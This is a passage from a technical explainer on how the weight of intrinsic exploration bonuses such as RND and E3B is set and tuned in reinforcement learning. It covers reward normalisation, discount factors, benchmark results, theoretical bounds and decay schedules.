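Advantages are linear in the rewards, so doubling A_E affects the policy in the same way as doubling every extrinsic reward. RND's β of 0.5 comes from this equivalence and applies to a clipped reward and a normalised bonus.

Dividing by the spread of the returns removes the arbitrary units. If one random network produces errors 100 times as large as another's, its returns also vary 100 times as much, and the division cancels the difference. The system does not subtract a mean, so the bonus stays positive.

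This division can keep the bonus from fading, because the divisor shrinks along with the bonus, but how well it does so depends on how far back the running estimate reaches. Suppose that the bonuses and the spread of the returns both fall to a tenth halfway through training. An estimate based only on recent steps would soon bring the bonus back to its old size. An estimate based on all steps so far would still be at least 0.7 times its old value at the end of training, so the normalised bonus would have fallen at least sevenfold. Burda and colleagues write that the intrinsic reward "disappears over time", which suggests that their estimate reaches far back.

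Step 6 trains the predictor on only a random quarter of the experience so that the bonus doesn't fade sooner when more games run in parallel. Burda and colleagues started with 32 parallel games. With 128, the predictor would have seen four times as much experience per round, so they trained it on a quarter of that and the policy on all of it. When they added more parallel games in this way, the agents scored higher after a similar number of updates, probably because the policy could learn to follow a bonus before it disappeared.

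### Two value functions and two discount factors

To estimate the extrinsic and intrinsic returns separately, Burda and colleagues use one network with two outputs, called value heads. The total value is then

V = V_E + V_I

Each value head can have its own discount factor. Burda and colleagues chose γ_E = 0.999 for the extrinsic reward and γ_I = 0.99 for the intrinsic bonus. An extrinsic reward 500 steps away keeps 61% of its value, while a bonus at that distance keeps 0.7%. The agent can therefore plan for a distant key without planning for every bonus it might collect over the next thousand steps.

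The intrinsic discount factor, γ_I, also acts as a weight. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 makes a steady bonus ten times as valuable at the same β. Dividing the bonus by the spread of the returns offsets part of this, because the spread usually grows too. Still, the bonus may have quite different importance in two papers that report the same β.

Two discount factors can also make an agent's plans inconsistent. Suppose a goal worth 1 is one action away, and the agent can wait instead and collect a weighted bonus of 0.005 per step. The goal reward is discounted by 0.999 per step and the bonus by 0.99. Going now is worth 1. Waiting one step and then going is worth slightly more, 0.005 + 0.999 = 1.004. Waiting for ever is worth only 0.005/(1 − 0.99) = 0.5, so an agent that chose at every step to wait one more would end up with the worst of the three outcomes. This can't happen with a single discount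 factor, because waiting once and waiting for ever then become better than going now at the same size of bonus. Burda and colleagues do not discuss the problem, and it is unclear how often it affects trained agents.

### Returns that continue past "game over"

The heads also differ in what happens when a game ends. The extrinsic return is episodic, meaning it stops there, as usual. The intrinsic return is non-episodic. It continues into the next game, so the value of the last state includes the bonuses the agent can expect after restarting.

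Burda and colleagues argue for this with the example of a player who attempts a difficult jump to reach what may be a secret room. If she fails, she only has to replay the familiar opening. But if all future reward ends with the game, she loses that reward when she fails, and she may become too cautious to try. A positive bonus that stops at "game over" also rewards staying alive. In many games, staying alive is part of the task, so the bonus would carry information about the task as well as about novelty.

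The same treatment would not work for the extrinsic reward. If a game offered an easy reward near the start, the agent could collect it, lose on purpose, and repeat this forever.

### What the ablations found

Burda and colleagues tested some of these choices in ablations (experiments that change one part of a method at a time), all on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

Agents trained on the bonus alone explored more rooms with non-episodic returns than with episodic ones. When the extrinsic reward was added, with both discount factors at 0.99, agents with non-episodic bonuses still found more rooms, but the difference was smaller and the mean scores were about the same. Burda and colleagues suggest the difference was smaller because the extrinsic reward preserved useful behaviour.

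They had also expected two value heads to help by themselves, because the extrinsic reward follows fixed rules while the bonus keeps changing. But when both returns were episodic, a single head did slightly better than two. The reason to use two heads is therefore that they allow the bonus to continue past the end of the game and each reward to have its own discount factor.

Raising γ_E from 0.99 to 0.999, with γ_I at 0.99, greatly improved the scores. Raising γ_I to 0.999 as well made them worse. This was surprising because agents trained on the bonus alone had explored more rooms at γ_I = 0.999, with one run reaching 21. A possible explanation is that the longer horizon makes the bonus interfere more with the task, which cannot matter when there is no task reward.

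The results on discount factors need some caution because the best setting performed very differently when it was rerun with ten new seeds (the random starting points of a run). The original results were averages over five runs with an earlier version of the code. Burda and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to outliers, since a run's result can depend on a single choice, such as whether the agent goes left or right from the first room. Differences in the code may also have contributed. They reported no test of the coefficients 2 and 1, or of training without the division in step 2.

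### Normalising the extrinsic reward too

RND rescales the bonus but only clips the extrinsic reward, so β can still mean different things in a game that pays at every step and one that pays once an hour. Chen and colleagues therefore tested a variant that normalises both, which they call Ext-norm-RND. Each parallel copy of the game keeps a running total of its extrinsic rewards,

R̄ ← γ·R̄ + r_ext

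and the system divides each new reward by the standard deviation of these totals across the copies. (The printed formula divides by the variance, but the text says standard deviation. Only the standard deviation makes the units cancel. With the variance, a game that paid ten times as much would end up with rewards a tenth of the size.)

Dividing rewards by the standard deviation of the totals makes rare rewards larger and frequent ones smaller. If one of 128 copies has just found a reward of 1 and the other totals are all zero, the standard deviation is about 0.09 and the reward counts as 11. In a game where the standard deviation is 10, a reward of 1 counts as 0.1. Pîslar and colleagues similarly applied one scaling method to both the extrinsic and the intrinsic value estimates of their agent.

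Across 61 Atari games, Chen and colleagues found that the variant outperformed the original RND, especially in games where RND had done worse than an agent with no bonus. The mean score rose from 3,972 to 13,474 in *James Bond* and from 9,181 to 21,409 in *Time Pilot*, but it fell from 13,036 to 2,860 in *Gopher* and from 3,445 to 1,731 in *Frostbite*. In the 30 games where RND had beaten the agent with no bonus, the median score fell from 1.22 to 1.05 times that agent's score. We would expect some of this fall even if the variant were no worse, because Chen and colleagues selected these games for RND's good results, some of which were probably luck. Normalising both rewards seems to be a better default than normalising only the bonus, but one weight still does not suit every game.

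### When the weight cancels out

Many PPO programs also rescale the advantages, and this has a consequence for β that is easy to miss. Before each update they standardise the advantages, which means subtracting the mean of the batch and dividing by its standard deviation. The documentation of DI-engine, a library of reinforcement learning code, gives the formula

A_std = (A − mean(A))/(std(A) + 10⁻⁸)

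where the small constant prevents division by zero.

Burda and colleagues do not mention this standardisation step, but it is probably common in agents that use RND. CleanRL's *Random Network Distillation (RND)* describes an independent implementation of RND that otherwise follows the library's ordinary PPO program for Atari. PettingZoo's *CleanRL* tutorial includes a PPO program in the same style, with standardisation on by default.

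Now suppose that the agent has not yet found any extrinsic reward, and that V_E is zero everywhere. Every A_E is then zero, and the combined advantage is A = β·A_I. Its mean is β times the mean of A_I, and its standard deviation is β times that of A_I. Leaving out the small constant,

A_std = (β·A_I − β·mean(A_I))/(β·std(A_I)) = (A_I − mean(A_I))/std(A_I)

The weight has disappeared. Take a batch of four actions with intrinsic advantages of 0.8, 0.2, 0 and −0.6. At β = 1, their mean is 0.1 and their standard deviation is 0.5. At β = 0.01, all of these numbers are a hundred times smaller, and the standardised advantages are the same. The last two rows of the table show what happens if the fourth action also has an extrinsic advantage of 1:

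| Standardised advantage | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extrinsic reward, β = 1 | 1.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| No extrinsic reward, β = 0.01 | 1.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| Extrinsic advantage for action 4, β = 1 | 1.52 | −0.51 | −1.18 | 0.17 |
| Extrinsic advantage for action 4, β = 0.01 | −0.57 | −0.58 | −0.59 | 1.73 |

Once there is an extrinsic reward, the bonus weight β determines which action the update favours most. Before that, a small β does not reduce exploration unless it is zero, which removes the bonus.

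In *Montezuma's Revenge* this phase is short, because even a random agent finds the first key about once every few dozen rounds, and a training run has 30,000 rounds. If an agent needs most of its training to find the first reward, β has almost no effect on the policy until then. If it never finds a reward, trying other weights is unlikely to help.

Standardisation also cancels the effect of the fading bonus during this phase. If every intrinsic advantage shrinks to a hundredth of its earlier size, the update stays the same size, so the agent follows small differences in novelty, some of which may be noise, as strongly as it once followed large ones.

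The cancellation is not exact in practice. A new value network does not predict exactly zero, so A_E contains small errors at first. If β is very small, these errors can outweigh the bonus and push the policy in arbitrary directions until V_E learns to predict zero. The constant of 10⁻⁸ matters only for far smaller weights.

β can also still act through the value loss, the squared error that the value function trains to reduce. If a program multiplies the bonus by β and trains a single value function on the sum, a weight ten times larger makes the value loss up to a hundred times larger. The policy and the value function often share most of their network, so a large value loss can crowd out what the policy needs from the shared layers. Many programs also limit the total size of each update's gradient, as Chen and colleagues did, in which case a large value loss leaves less room for the policy.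 With two heads and the weight applied only to the advantages, V_I trains on the unweighted bonus, and β does not enter the value loss.

The entropy term is a small extra reward for keeping the policy random, with a coefficient of 0.001 in RND. Without standardisation, its strength relative to the bonus depends on β. Reducing β from 1 to 0.01 makes the intrinsic advantages a hundred times smaller but leaves the entropy term unchanged, so the policy becomes more random and follows novelty less. Standardising the advantages removes this direct dependence on β before the first extrinsic reward. Gradient clipping can still shrink both terms together when the value loss is large.

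## How much does the weight affect exploration and task scores?

The most direct way to measure a bonus's effect is to train the same agent with the bonus (weight β > 0) and without it (β = 0). Early papers rarely made this comparison across many games. They often tested a bonus mainly on *Montezuma's Revenge* and introduced it together with a new learning algorithm or longer training, so it was hard to tell which change had raised the score.

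### Several bonuses on one agent

Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, compared agents that differed only in their bonus. Every agent trained for 200 million frames using Rainbow, an algorithm that learns a value for each action and combines several earlier improvements to that approach. All the agents, including the one without a bonus, used ε-greedy exploration, which means taking a random action some of the time (here, 100% of the time at first and 1% after a million frames).

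Taïga and colleagues tuned each bonus only on *Montezuma's Revenge*, using the final score over five runs, and then kept the same settings for every other game. The pseudo-count bonus needs a model that assigns probabilities to screens, and CTS and PixelCNN are two such models.

| Bonus | Weights tried | Values tried for a second setting | Best weight β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-count, CTS | 8, from 0.0001 to 0.5 | none | 0.0005 |
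| Pseudo-count, PixelCNN | 5, from 0.05 to 5 | 5 | 0.1 |
| ICM | 9, from 0.0005 to 2 | 6 | 0.005 |
| RND | 8, from 0.0001 to 0.5 | 5 | 0.0001 |

The first two bonuses use the same formula, 1/√N̂, but their best weights differ by a factor of 200. Bellemare and colleagues had used a CTS pseudo-count with an older learning algorithm and a weight of 0.05, which is 100 times the best value for Rainbow. A published weight may therefore be far off for another agent, even with the same kind of bonus in the same game. For RND, the best weight was the smallest one tested, so a smaller one might have worked better.

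On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent without a bonus did poorly. The agents with a bonus all consistently reached 2,500 points, and the one using the CTS pseudo-count, the oldest of the bonuses, reached 5,000. On the other hard exploration games, Taïga and colleagues saw no visible difference between the bonuses and plain ε-greedy, though ε-greedy clearly beat the other methods on *Gravitar*. On easy games such as *Asterix* and *Space Invaders*, RND and ICM only matched ε-greedy, and the pseudo-count agent did worse on all of these games except *Seaquest*.

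This study tested the bonuses without the full agents that their inventors had built around them. Its RND agent used only the bonus formula from Burda and colleagues' paper and left out the other techniques, several of which had mattered for that paper's scores. Burda and colleagues had also trained for about ten times as long. Still, the results show that adding a bonus to a good agent isn't enough to raise its scores on sparse-reward games in general. *On Bonus Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taiga, Fedus and colleagues, 2020), a later version of the work, warns in its abstract of progress "obfuscated by good results on a single domain".

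### RND against no bonus in 61 games

Chen and colleagues made the comparison on a larger scale, using PPO. They trained agents on 61 Atari games for about 49 million steps each, or twice that on *Montezuma's Revenge*, with at least five runs per game. One agent learned only from the extrinsic reward, while the other also received the RND bonus at β = 1, the single weight that had worked best across games.

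They then paired every RND run with every no-bonus run of the same game and counted how often RND scored higher, counting ties as half. The proportion was 0.49 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52). Across all the games, adding the bonus was about as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

The average hides large effects in both directions, as these mean scores show:

| Game | No bonus (β = 0) | RND (β = 1) |
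|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0.2 | 2,280 |
| *Venture* | 102 | 1,150 |
| *Frostbite* | 1,011 | 3,445 |
| *Gopher* | 5,544 | 13,036 |
| *Gravitar* | 1,682 | 1,090 |
| *Battle Zone* | 83,826 | 47,128 |
| *Time Pilot* | 19,545 | 9,181 |
| *James Bond* | 13,416 | 3,972 |
| *Elevator Action* | 45,704 | 9,778 |

Reward sparsity does not fully predict the effect of the bonus. The bonus more than doubled the score in *Gopher*, where the agent found plenty of reward without it. Taïga and colleagues treat six games as hard to explore, and RND had the higher mean score in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Venture* but the lower mean score in *Freeway*, *Gravitar*, *Private Eye* and *Solaris*. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

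Chen and colleagues built a small navigation task to show how a bonus can lower the score. The agent sees only the squares around it and earns +1 for every step it spends at a spot at the top of the map. Each episode, dots appear at new random places in a corridor at the bottom, so they stay novel. Over five runs, agents with the RND bonus earned less than agents without it, because the dots were easier to find than the rewarded spot.

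### Changing the weight game by game

A single weight for 61 games might be wrong for many of them, so Chen and colleagues tried five weights in each of six games. The weights ranged from values that made the bonus negligible next to the extrinsic reward to values that made it far larger. The games were *Venture* and five in which RND had done worse than no bonus.

No choice of weight worked in every game. Weights that made the intrinsic and extrinsic rewards about equal in size helped RND substantially in *James Bond* (β = 23) but hurt it in *Yars' Revenge* (β = 30). Chen and colleagues used these results to argue for EIPO, their method of adjusting the weight during training.

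The results for *James Bond*, which is classed as an easy exploration game, are the oddest. Agents scored higher at β = 50, where the bonus was larger than the extrinsic reward, than at β = 0.1, where it was much smaller, even though adding the bonus at β = 1 had cut the score by 70%. Chen and colleagues call the relationship between weight and score "not intuitive" and do not explain it. Luck may account for part of it, since a handful of runs per setting leaves room for large errors. The variant with normalised extrinsic rewards did about as well at β = 1 as agents with no bonus, so the original drop in score may have had as much to do with the scale of the extrinsic reward as with the amount of exploration.

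### Three tested weights, and a collapse at the fourth

Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, test newer bonuses on agents with different kinds of memory. Their main task, MysteryPath, is a grid with an invisible path from a start square to a goal. If the agent steps off the path, it goes back to the start. The path stays the same for the 128 steps of an episode and then changes, so the agent has to find it by trial and error and remember what it has found.

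They tested two bonuses that depend on novelty within the episode. The first, E3B, pays

r_int = φ(o)ᵀ·C⁻¹·φ(o)

where φ(o) is a list of learned features of the current observation and C summarises the features of the observations so far in the episode. The bonus is large when the features differ from earlier ones. In a grid world, it works roughly like a count of visits to each square. The second, NovelD, uses the RND error w and pays for moving from a familiar place to a less familiar one:

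r_int = max(w(o′) − α·w(o), 0)

Here o′ is the next observation and α is a constant. NovelD gives an intrinsic reward for an observation only the first time the agent encounters it in an episode.

Malegaonkar and colleagues chose the weight by testing E3B on MysteryPath. The table gives the average success rate for agents with three types of memory network:

| Weight β | GRU | RetNet | GatedDeltaNet |
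|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.175 | 0.300 | 0.225 |
| 0.01 | 0.120 | 0.370 | 0.280 |
| 0.03 | 0.133 | 0.475 | 0.292 |

The two networks that had responded best to the bonus both collapsed when its weight, β, was raised from the chosen value of 0.03 to 0.1. After 5 million steps, agents succeeded in about 22% of episodes at β = 0.03 and in none at β = 0.1.

The best weight for these two networks probably lies between 0.01 and 0.1. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that 0.03 is a true optimum between two worse extremes, but their evidence doesn't establish that. The test at 0.1 used one run per network and stopped after a quarter of the normal training time, so it can't show whether the agents would never learn or would only learn slowly. The GRU scored best at the lowest weight, although the differences are small.

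The earlier loop example may explain the collapse. Reaching the goal in MysteryPath gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. With γ at 0.995, an agent gains by delaying the goal one step if that step brings more than 0.005 in weighted bonus. At β = 0.03, E3B's weighted bonus averaged 0.0207 per step. An agent that wandered for a whole episode at this rate would collect a discounted total of about 2, and at β = 0.1 it would collect about 6.5. The real totals would be lower, because E3B gives a smaller bonus for squares the agent has already visited, but at 0.1 the bonus can still easily outweigh the goal. At 0.03, the agents may already have been delaying the goal until late in the episode, which would not be visible in the success rate.

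### One weight under different task rewards

Malegaonkar and colleagues then kept β at 0.03 and changed the extrinsic reward, with ten runs for every combination. In the basic version, the agent receives 1 for reaching the goal and nothing else. A second version also charges 1/128 for every step off the path. A third adds 0.1 for every step of progress along the path. These are the final success rates with no bonus and with E3B:

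| Network | Goal only: none / E3B | With penalty: none / E3B | Progress reward: none / E3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 / 0.18 | 0.00 / 0.17 | 0.31 / 0.18 |
| RetNet | 0.16 / 0.56 | 0.00 / 0.55 | 0.75 / 0.61 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 / 0.63 | 0.00 / 0.58 | 0.67 / 0.65 |
| No memory | 0.06 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.05 / 0.01 |

The penalty has the largest effect. Without a bonus, no agent reached the goal in 20 million steps, whatever its memory. The agents learned to move around on squares they knew were safe until time ran out, for a total reward of zero. With either bonus, agents with memory first reached the goal within 10,000 steps.

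An agent can avoid the penalty only if it already knows the path, although Malegaonkar and colleagues call the penalty avoidable. In practice, the penalties for finding the path were small. GatedDeltaNet agents with E3B left the path about seven times per episode, which lowered their reward by around 0.05, and they reached the goal, worth 1, in most episodes. The agents without a bonus never received the goal reward, so they learned only that leaving the path lowered their reward.

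It is less clear how the bonus overcomes the penalty. E3B's bonus per step averaged 2.6 times the penalty and NovelD's only 0.3 times, yet both worked equally well for GatedDeltaNet. Malegaonkar and colleagues infer that the bonus doesn't need to outweigh the penalty. But NovelD gives a bonus only on first visits. If it gave one on one step in ten, for example, the bonus on those steps would average about three times the penalty. The bonus could therefore still outweigh the penalty when the agent tries a new square.

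With the progress reward, the same weight became harmful for E3B, which lowered the success rate of four of the five networks with memory and reduced the average over all five from 0.49 to 0.39. NovelD did little harm and raised the average slightly, to 0.51. The progress reward already taught the agents what they needed to learn, so a large bonus at every step mostly interfered with learning.

A frequent extrinsic reward doesn't always make the bonus unnecessary, however. In a fourth version, the agents received small payments for returning to squares they had visited. Without a bonus, the success rates of agents with memory fell to between 0.02 and 0.07. With the E3B bonus, the RetNet and GatedDeltaNet agents recovered to about 0.55 and 0.62. Whether the extrinsic reward leads the agent towards the solution matters more than how often the agent receives it, which may also help explain why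 the frequency of rewards was a poor guide in the Atari results.

The table also shows a limit on what any weight can achieve. Agents without memory did worse with E3B in the basic version. The bonus led them to explore, but they couldn't remember which squares were safe.

### The working range in other recent tests

In other tests from 2025 and 2026, the best weight also depended on how much exploration the task needed. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied the scale of a bonus in several small control tasks. A larger bonus improved results in River Swim, which is hard to explore, and worsened them in Puddle World and Mountain Car, which need little exploration.

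*Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) tested weights of 0, 3, 10 and 30 on a bonus for states where the agent has many options, with five runs each. On a task with a single cube, a weight of 10 was best and a weight of 3 was barely better than no bonus. In a maze, all three positive weights helped. The range of useful weights can be narrow in one task and wide in another with the same bonus and algorithm.

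The best weight can also depend on the algorithm. *World Model Agents with Change-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) used the same bonus with two algorithms, IMPALA and DreamerV3. The best weight was 0.0025 for both in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. In Crafter, a survival game, it was 0.005 for IMPALA and 0.001 for DreamerV3. Each choice is based on a single training run, so the fivefold difference in Crafter could be partly luck.

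Results for agents based on language models look similar. For agents that act on images and text, *What You Think is What You See* (2026) found that weights from 0.1 to 0.3 worked best. A weight of 0.5 distracted the agent, and with a weight set too low, it explored too little. In mathematical reasoning, *Guided-RLVR* (2026) obtained its best accuracy at 0.01, the lowest of three weights.

If the weight is too low, the agent doesn't find the extrinsic reward, and if it is too high, the agent gains more from collecting the bonus than from doing the task. The lowest weight that works depends on how hard the reward is to find and on anything that discourages the agent from looking, such as a penalty. The highest depends on how much bonus the agent can collect by putting off the task. If the reward is small and hard to find, and novelty is plentiful, there may be no fixed weight that works. Nguyen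 and Nguyen (2026) point out in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* that a fixed weight also treats all states alike, even though exploring from one state may often lead to extrinsic reward while exploring from another leads only to more novelty.

### How far tuning inflates published results

Most papers choose the weight by search, often on the same tasks they report results for. For example, *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni, 2025) tried four weights for two of its methods in MiniGrid and kept those with the highest return during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Intrinsic Reward Model* (2025) tried four starting weights and chose 0.25 for MiniGrid and 0.1 for Procgen and a set of Atari games. Because 0.1 was the lowest weight tried, the best weight for Procgen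 and the Atari games may be lower.

This kind of search can inflate results in two ways, the first of which is luck. Suppose eight weights are equally good and a researcher tests each with five runs. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the best of the eight averages will exceed the true mean by about 0.6 standard deviations of a single run. With 54 settings, the number of combinations in Taïga and colleagues' search for ICM, the excess is about one standard deviation. The excess disappears when the researcher repeats the chosen setting with new random seeds. An agent without a bonus has fewer settings to search over, so it benefits less from luck.

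The second is that a weight can be better for the tuned task but no better elsewhere. The Atari results suggest that tuning mainly exaggerates how widely a bonus is useful. Chen and colleagues' agents went from 0.2 to 2,280 points on *Montezuma's Revenge* with a weight chosen for all 61 games, so the gain on that game is real. But in Taïga and colleagues' test, weights tuned on *Montezuma's Revenge* gave no general advantage in the other hard games. Tuning can also correct a result that is too pessimistic, as in *James Bond*, where RND looked much worse with the default weight than with a tuned one.

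None of these studies compares tuning the weight for each game with using a single weight across a whole set of games, so the total amount by which per-game tuning inflates scores is unknown. Chen and colleagues came closest, with six games. Part of the reason is that tuning takes so much computation. If Taïga and colleagues tried all 54 settings for ICM with five runs each, the search took 54 billion frames, or about 28 years of play at 60 frames per second, for one bonus in one game. Learning curves usually leave out these frames, although an agent facing a new task would need its own search.

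## How is the weight chosen before training starts?

Most designers who fix the weight in advance train agents with several weights and keep the weight that works best. Others set a schedule that lowers the weight during training. In very small problems, designers can also derive the weight from a proof.

### Weights from a proof

The proofs cover tabular problems, which are small enough for the agent to keep a separate table entry for every action in every state. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, analysed an algorithm called MBIE-EB. For each action in each state, the agent records the number of times it has tried the action (n), the average reward R̂, and the proportion of tries T̂ that led to each next state. It then computes the value of every action as if these records were exact, with a bonus added:

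Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ·Σ T̂(s′|s, a)·max Q(s′, a′) + β/√n(s, a)

The sum is over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in each. The agent takes the action with the highest value.

The bonus is the width of a confidence interval. Each try of an action gives one sample of its true value, namely the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, each sample lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of random samples, then limits the chance that the average of n samples is too low by β/√n or more. That chance is at most

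exp(−2β²(1−γ)²)

The proof needs the estimates to hold for all |S| states and |A| actions, after each of up to m tries. (After m tries of an action, the algorithm stops updating its records for it.) So Strehl and Littman allow each estimate a chance of failure of δ/(2|S||A|m), which adds up to δ/2. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for β gives

β = (1/(1−γ))·√(ln(2|S||A|m/δ)/2)

With this weight, the agent almost never underestimates an action. If it acts badly, that is because it is heading for something it has rarely tried, which can happen only a limited number of times. Strehl and Littman proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's expected return is within ε of the best possible on all but a limited number of steps.

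Take a problem with 100 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.99, and assume δ = 0.05 and m = 1,000. The logarithm is ln(16,000,000) = 16.6, so

β = 100·√(16.6/2) ≈ 288

The choice of m has little effect on β, because m is inside the logarithm. At m = 10 billion, β is 404. The proof needs an m of that order. One of its conditions alone requires about 27 billion tries of each action in each state to bring the agent within 1 of the best return, where the largest possible return is 100.

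A weight of 288 makes the bonus for a first try almost three times the largest possible return. According to the waiting formula for a fading bonus, an agent one step from a goal worth 1 would stay where it was for about 830 million visits. Andres and colleagues used a weight of 0.005, about 58,000 times smaller, on a count bonus of the same form, also at γ = 0.99 and with task rewards of at most 1.

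### A greedier bonus

Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, derived a weight for a bonus that shrinks faster. Their algorithm, BEB (Bayesian Exploration Bonus), uses

β/(1 + n), with β = 2H²

where H is the number of steps the agent plans ahead, and n includes some imaginary tries that represent its prior beliefs. The aim is to do nearly as well as an ideal Bayesian learner, which explores only if the knowledge is likely to pay off within H steps. Kolter and Ng showed that 2H²/(1 + n) is enough to cover whatever the ideal learner could gain from learning more.

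At H = 100, the weight is 20,000, much larger than MBIE-EB's 288. But the bonus falls to 0.1 after 200,000 tries, while MBIE-EB's bonus takes 8.3 million tries to fall that far.

The faster decline can leave the agent stuck with the worse action, which Kolter and Ng illustrate with a choice between two. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4, and the other always gives a known reward slightly below 3/4. A run of bad luck can make the first action look worse than the second, and a bonus that shrinks faster than 1/√n may be too small to make up for it. The agent then switches to the second action for good, because nothing it sees there will change its estimate of the first. For any such bonus, there is a problem where this happens with a probability of more than 15%. However, the loss may be small, and Kolter and Ng describe the example as fairly extreme.

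Both pairs of researchers also tested their algorithms, and both chose the weights by search instead of using their own formulas:

| Problem | Algorithm | Weight from the proof | Best weight found |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim (6 states) | MBIE-EB | 54 | 0.4 |
| SixArms (7 states) | MBIE-EB | 56 | 0.8 |
| Chain (5 states) | BEB | 72 | 2.5 |

The first two weights from the proof assume δ = 0.05 and a run of m = 5,000 steps. All the weights for these two problems are multiples of the largest reward. Kolter and Ng note that theoretical weights are typically much larger than the best ones in practice. They are larger because the proofs have to cover the hardest problem of a given size, and Hoeffding's inequality allows for returns that vary as widely as possible. But the proof no longer covers an agent with a weight of 0.4.

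### Why the guarantee does not extend to neural networks

*Exploration Bonus for Regret Minimization in Discrete and Continuous Average Reward MDPs* describes guarantees for such bonuses in finite problems and notes that their simple structure allowed deep reinforcement learning to adopt them. The proof for MBIE-EB relies on several things that a deep agent doesn't have.

MBIE-EB uses an exact count of visits. An RND error is usually smaller for familiar states, but no theorem bounds how wrong a value estimate can be at a given error. MBIE-EB also recalculates its values as its records change, so a bonus in a distant state immediately raises the value of every known route to it. A neural network learns these higher values slowly, from whatever experience the agent happens to collect.

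MBIE-EB also starts every untried action at the highest possible value, 1/(1−γ). A new value network typically predicts values close to zero, so the agent has no particular reason to try an action until it has already tried it and received the bonus.

The number of states is also a problem, because the guarantee depends on trying the same action in the same state many times, which almost never happens when the states are screens. The weight is not the cause, since the formula would give a β of only about 3,400 even with 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible screens. Strehl and Littman left infinite state spaces to future work.

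Deep agents have therefore kept the 1/√n form of the bonus but not the weight that goes with it.

### What a search costs

A grid search trains agents with every combination of a few values for each setting, so the number of combinations grows quickly as settings are added. In *Automatic Intrinsic Reward Shaping for Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Yuan, Li and colleagues searched over three starting weights, four decay rates, and two settings specific to their method, one with five values and the other with three, for a total of 180 combinations. If they ran each combination once on all three of their small grid worlds, the search took 576 million steps. The final results for their method, with five runs per task, took 16 million.

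The best starting weight was 0.1 in an empty 16×16 room, 0.005 in DoorKey on a 6×6 grid, and 0.01 in DoorKey on an 8×8 grid. So the best weight doubled when the DoorKey grid got slightly larger, and it was 10 to 20 times higher in the empty room than in DoorKey. The true difference may be larger, because 0.1 and 0.005 were the highest and lowest values tried.

A coarse search can also miss the range of weights that work. *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (2021) tested nine weights from 0.01 to 100, and separately varied how fast the bonus faded. With many of these settings, the agents scored far lower or learned nothing. Careful tuning mattered most in a task called Hallway, where exploring leads away from the extrinsic reward.

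Search works worst on tasks where exploration is hardest, because the extrinsic reward can be so rare that most settings score zero and the search can't rank them. Researchers may therefore tune on an easier task and hope that the result carries over. Andres and colleagues, for example, ran their grid search on one of the two easiest of their five tasks and got a weight of 0.05 for RND and ICM and 0.005 for visit counts. With these fixed weights, the count bonus failed on all three harder tasks and RND failed on two. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the bonuses and how much to the weights.

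The same problem arises when researchers reuse a weight for a different bonus. Malegaonkar and colleagues reused E3B's weight of 0.03 for NovelD, but NovelD's average bonus in MysteryPath was about a ninth of E3B's. Their comparison of the two therefore partly reflects the difference in bonus size.

### Exponential and sigmoid schedules

Exploration matters most early in training, so a natural idea is to start with a high weight and lower it. The simplest schedule is exponential decay:

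β_t = β_0·(1 − κ)ᵗ

The weight starts at β_0 and halves about every 0.69/κ steps. At κ = 0.00001, that is every 69,000 steps.

Yuan and colleagues included this schedule in their search, and κ = 0, meaning no decay, did best on all three tasks. This is surprising because their bonus does not vanish as states become familiar, so a schedule should have helped more. But the other rates may have decayed the weight too fast. If t counts every step in the environment, even the slowest of them leaves only 2% of the weight after 400,000 steps, the length of their shorter runs.

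Andres and colleagues used a modified sigmoid, which stays high for longer and then drops:

β_t = A + (K − A)/(1 + exp(−16·B·(1 − t/F)))²⁰

K is roughly the starting weight, A is the final one, and F is the planned length of training in frames. B controls the shape, and they set it to 0.5. With their example values of K = 0.05 and A = 0.0005, it compares as follows with an exponential decay between the same two weights:

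| Share of training completed | Sigmoid | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0497 | 0.0500 |
| 25% | 0.0476 | 0.0158 |
| 50% | 0.0349 | 0.0050 |
| 75% | 0.0044 | 0.0016 |
| 100% | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

A quarter of the way through training, the sigmoid schedule still has about 95% of its starting weight, while the exponential schedule has less than a third. The sigmoid is therefore better for an agent that takes a long time to find its first reward.

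### A schedule that follows the bonus

The third schedule that Andres and colleagues tested, adaptive decay, depends on how much bonus the agent is collecting. After each rollout (a batch of experience), the system computes

β = β_s·min(G/H, 1)

Here β_s is the fixed weight they would otherwise use, G is the intrinsic return of the current rollout, and H is the average intrinsic return of all rollouts so far.

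Suppose that β_s is 0.05, the average return so far is 10, and the current rollout's return is 4. The weight falls to 0.02, so the weighted return is 0.02 × 4 = 0.08. With the weight fixed at 0.05, it would have been 0.2. The schedule further reduces a bonus that has already shrunk because the agent has found less that is new.

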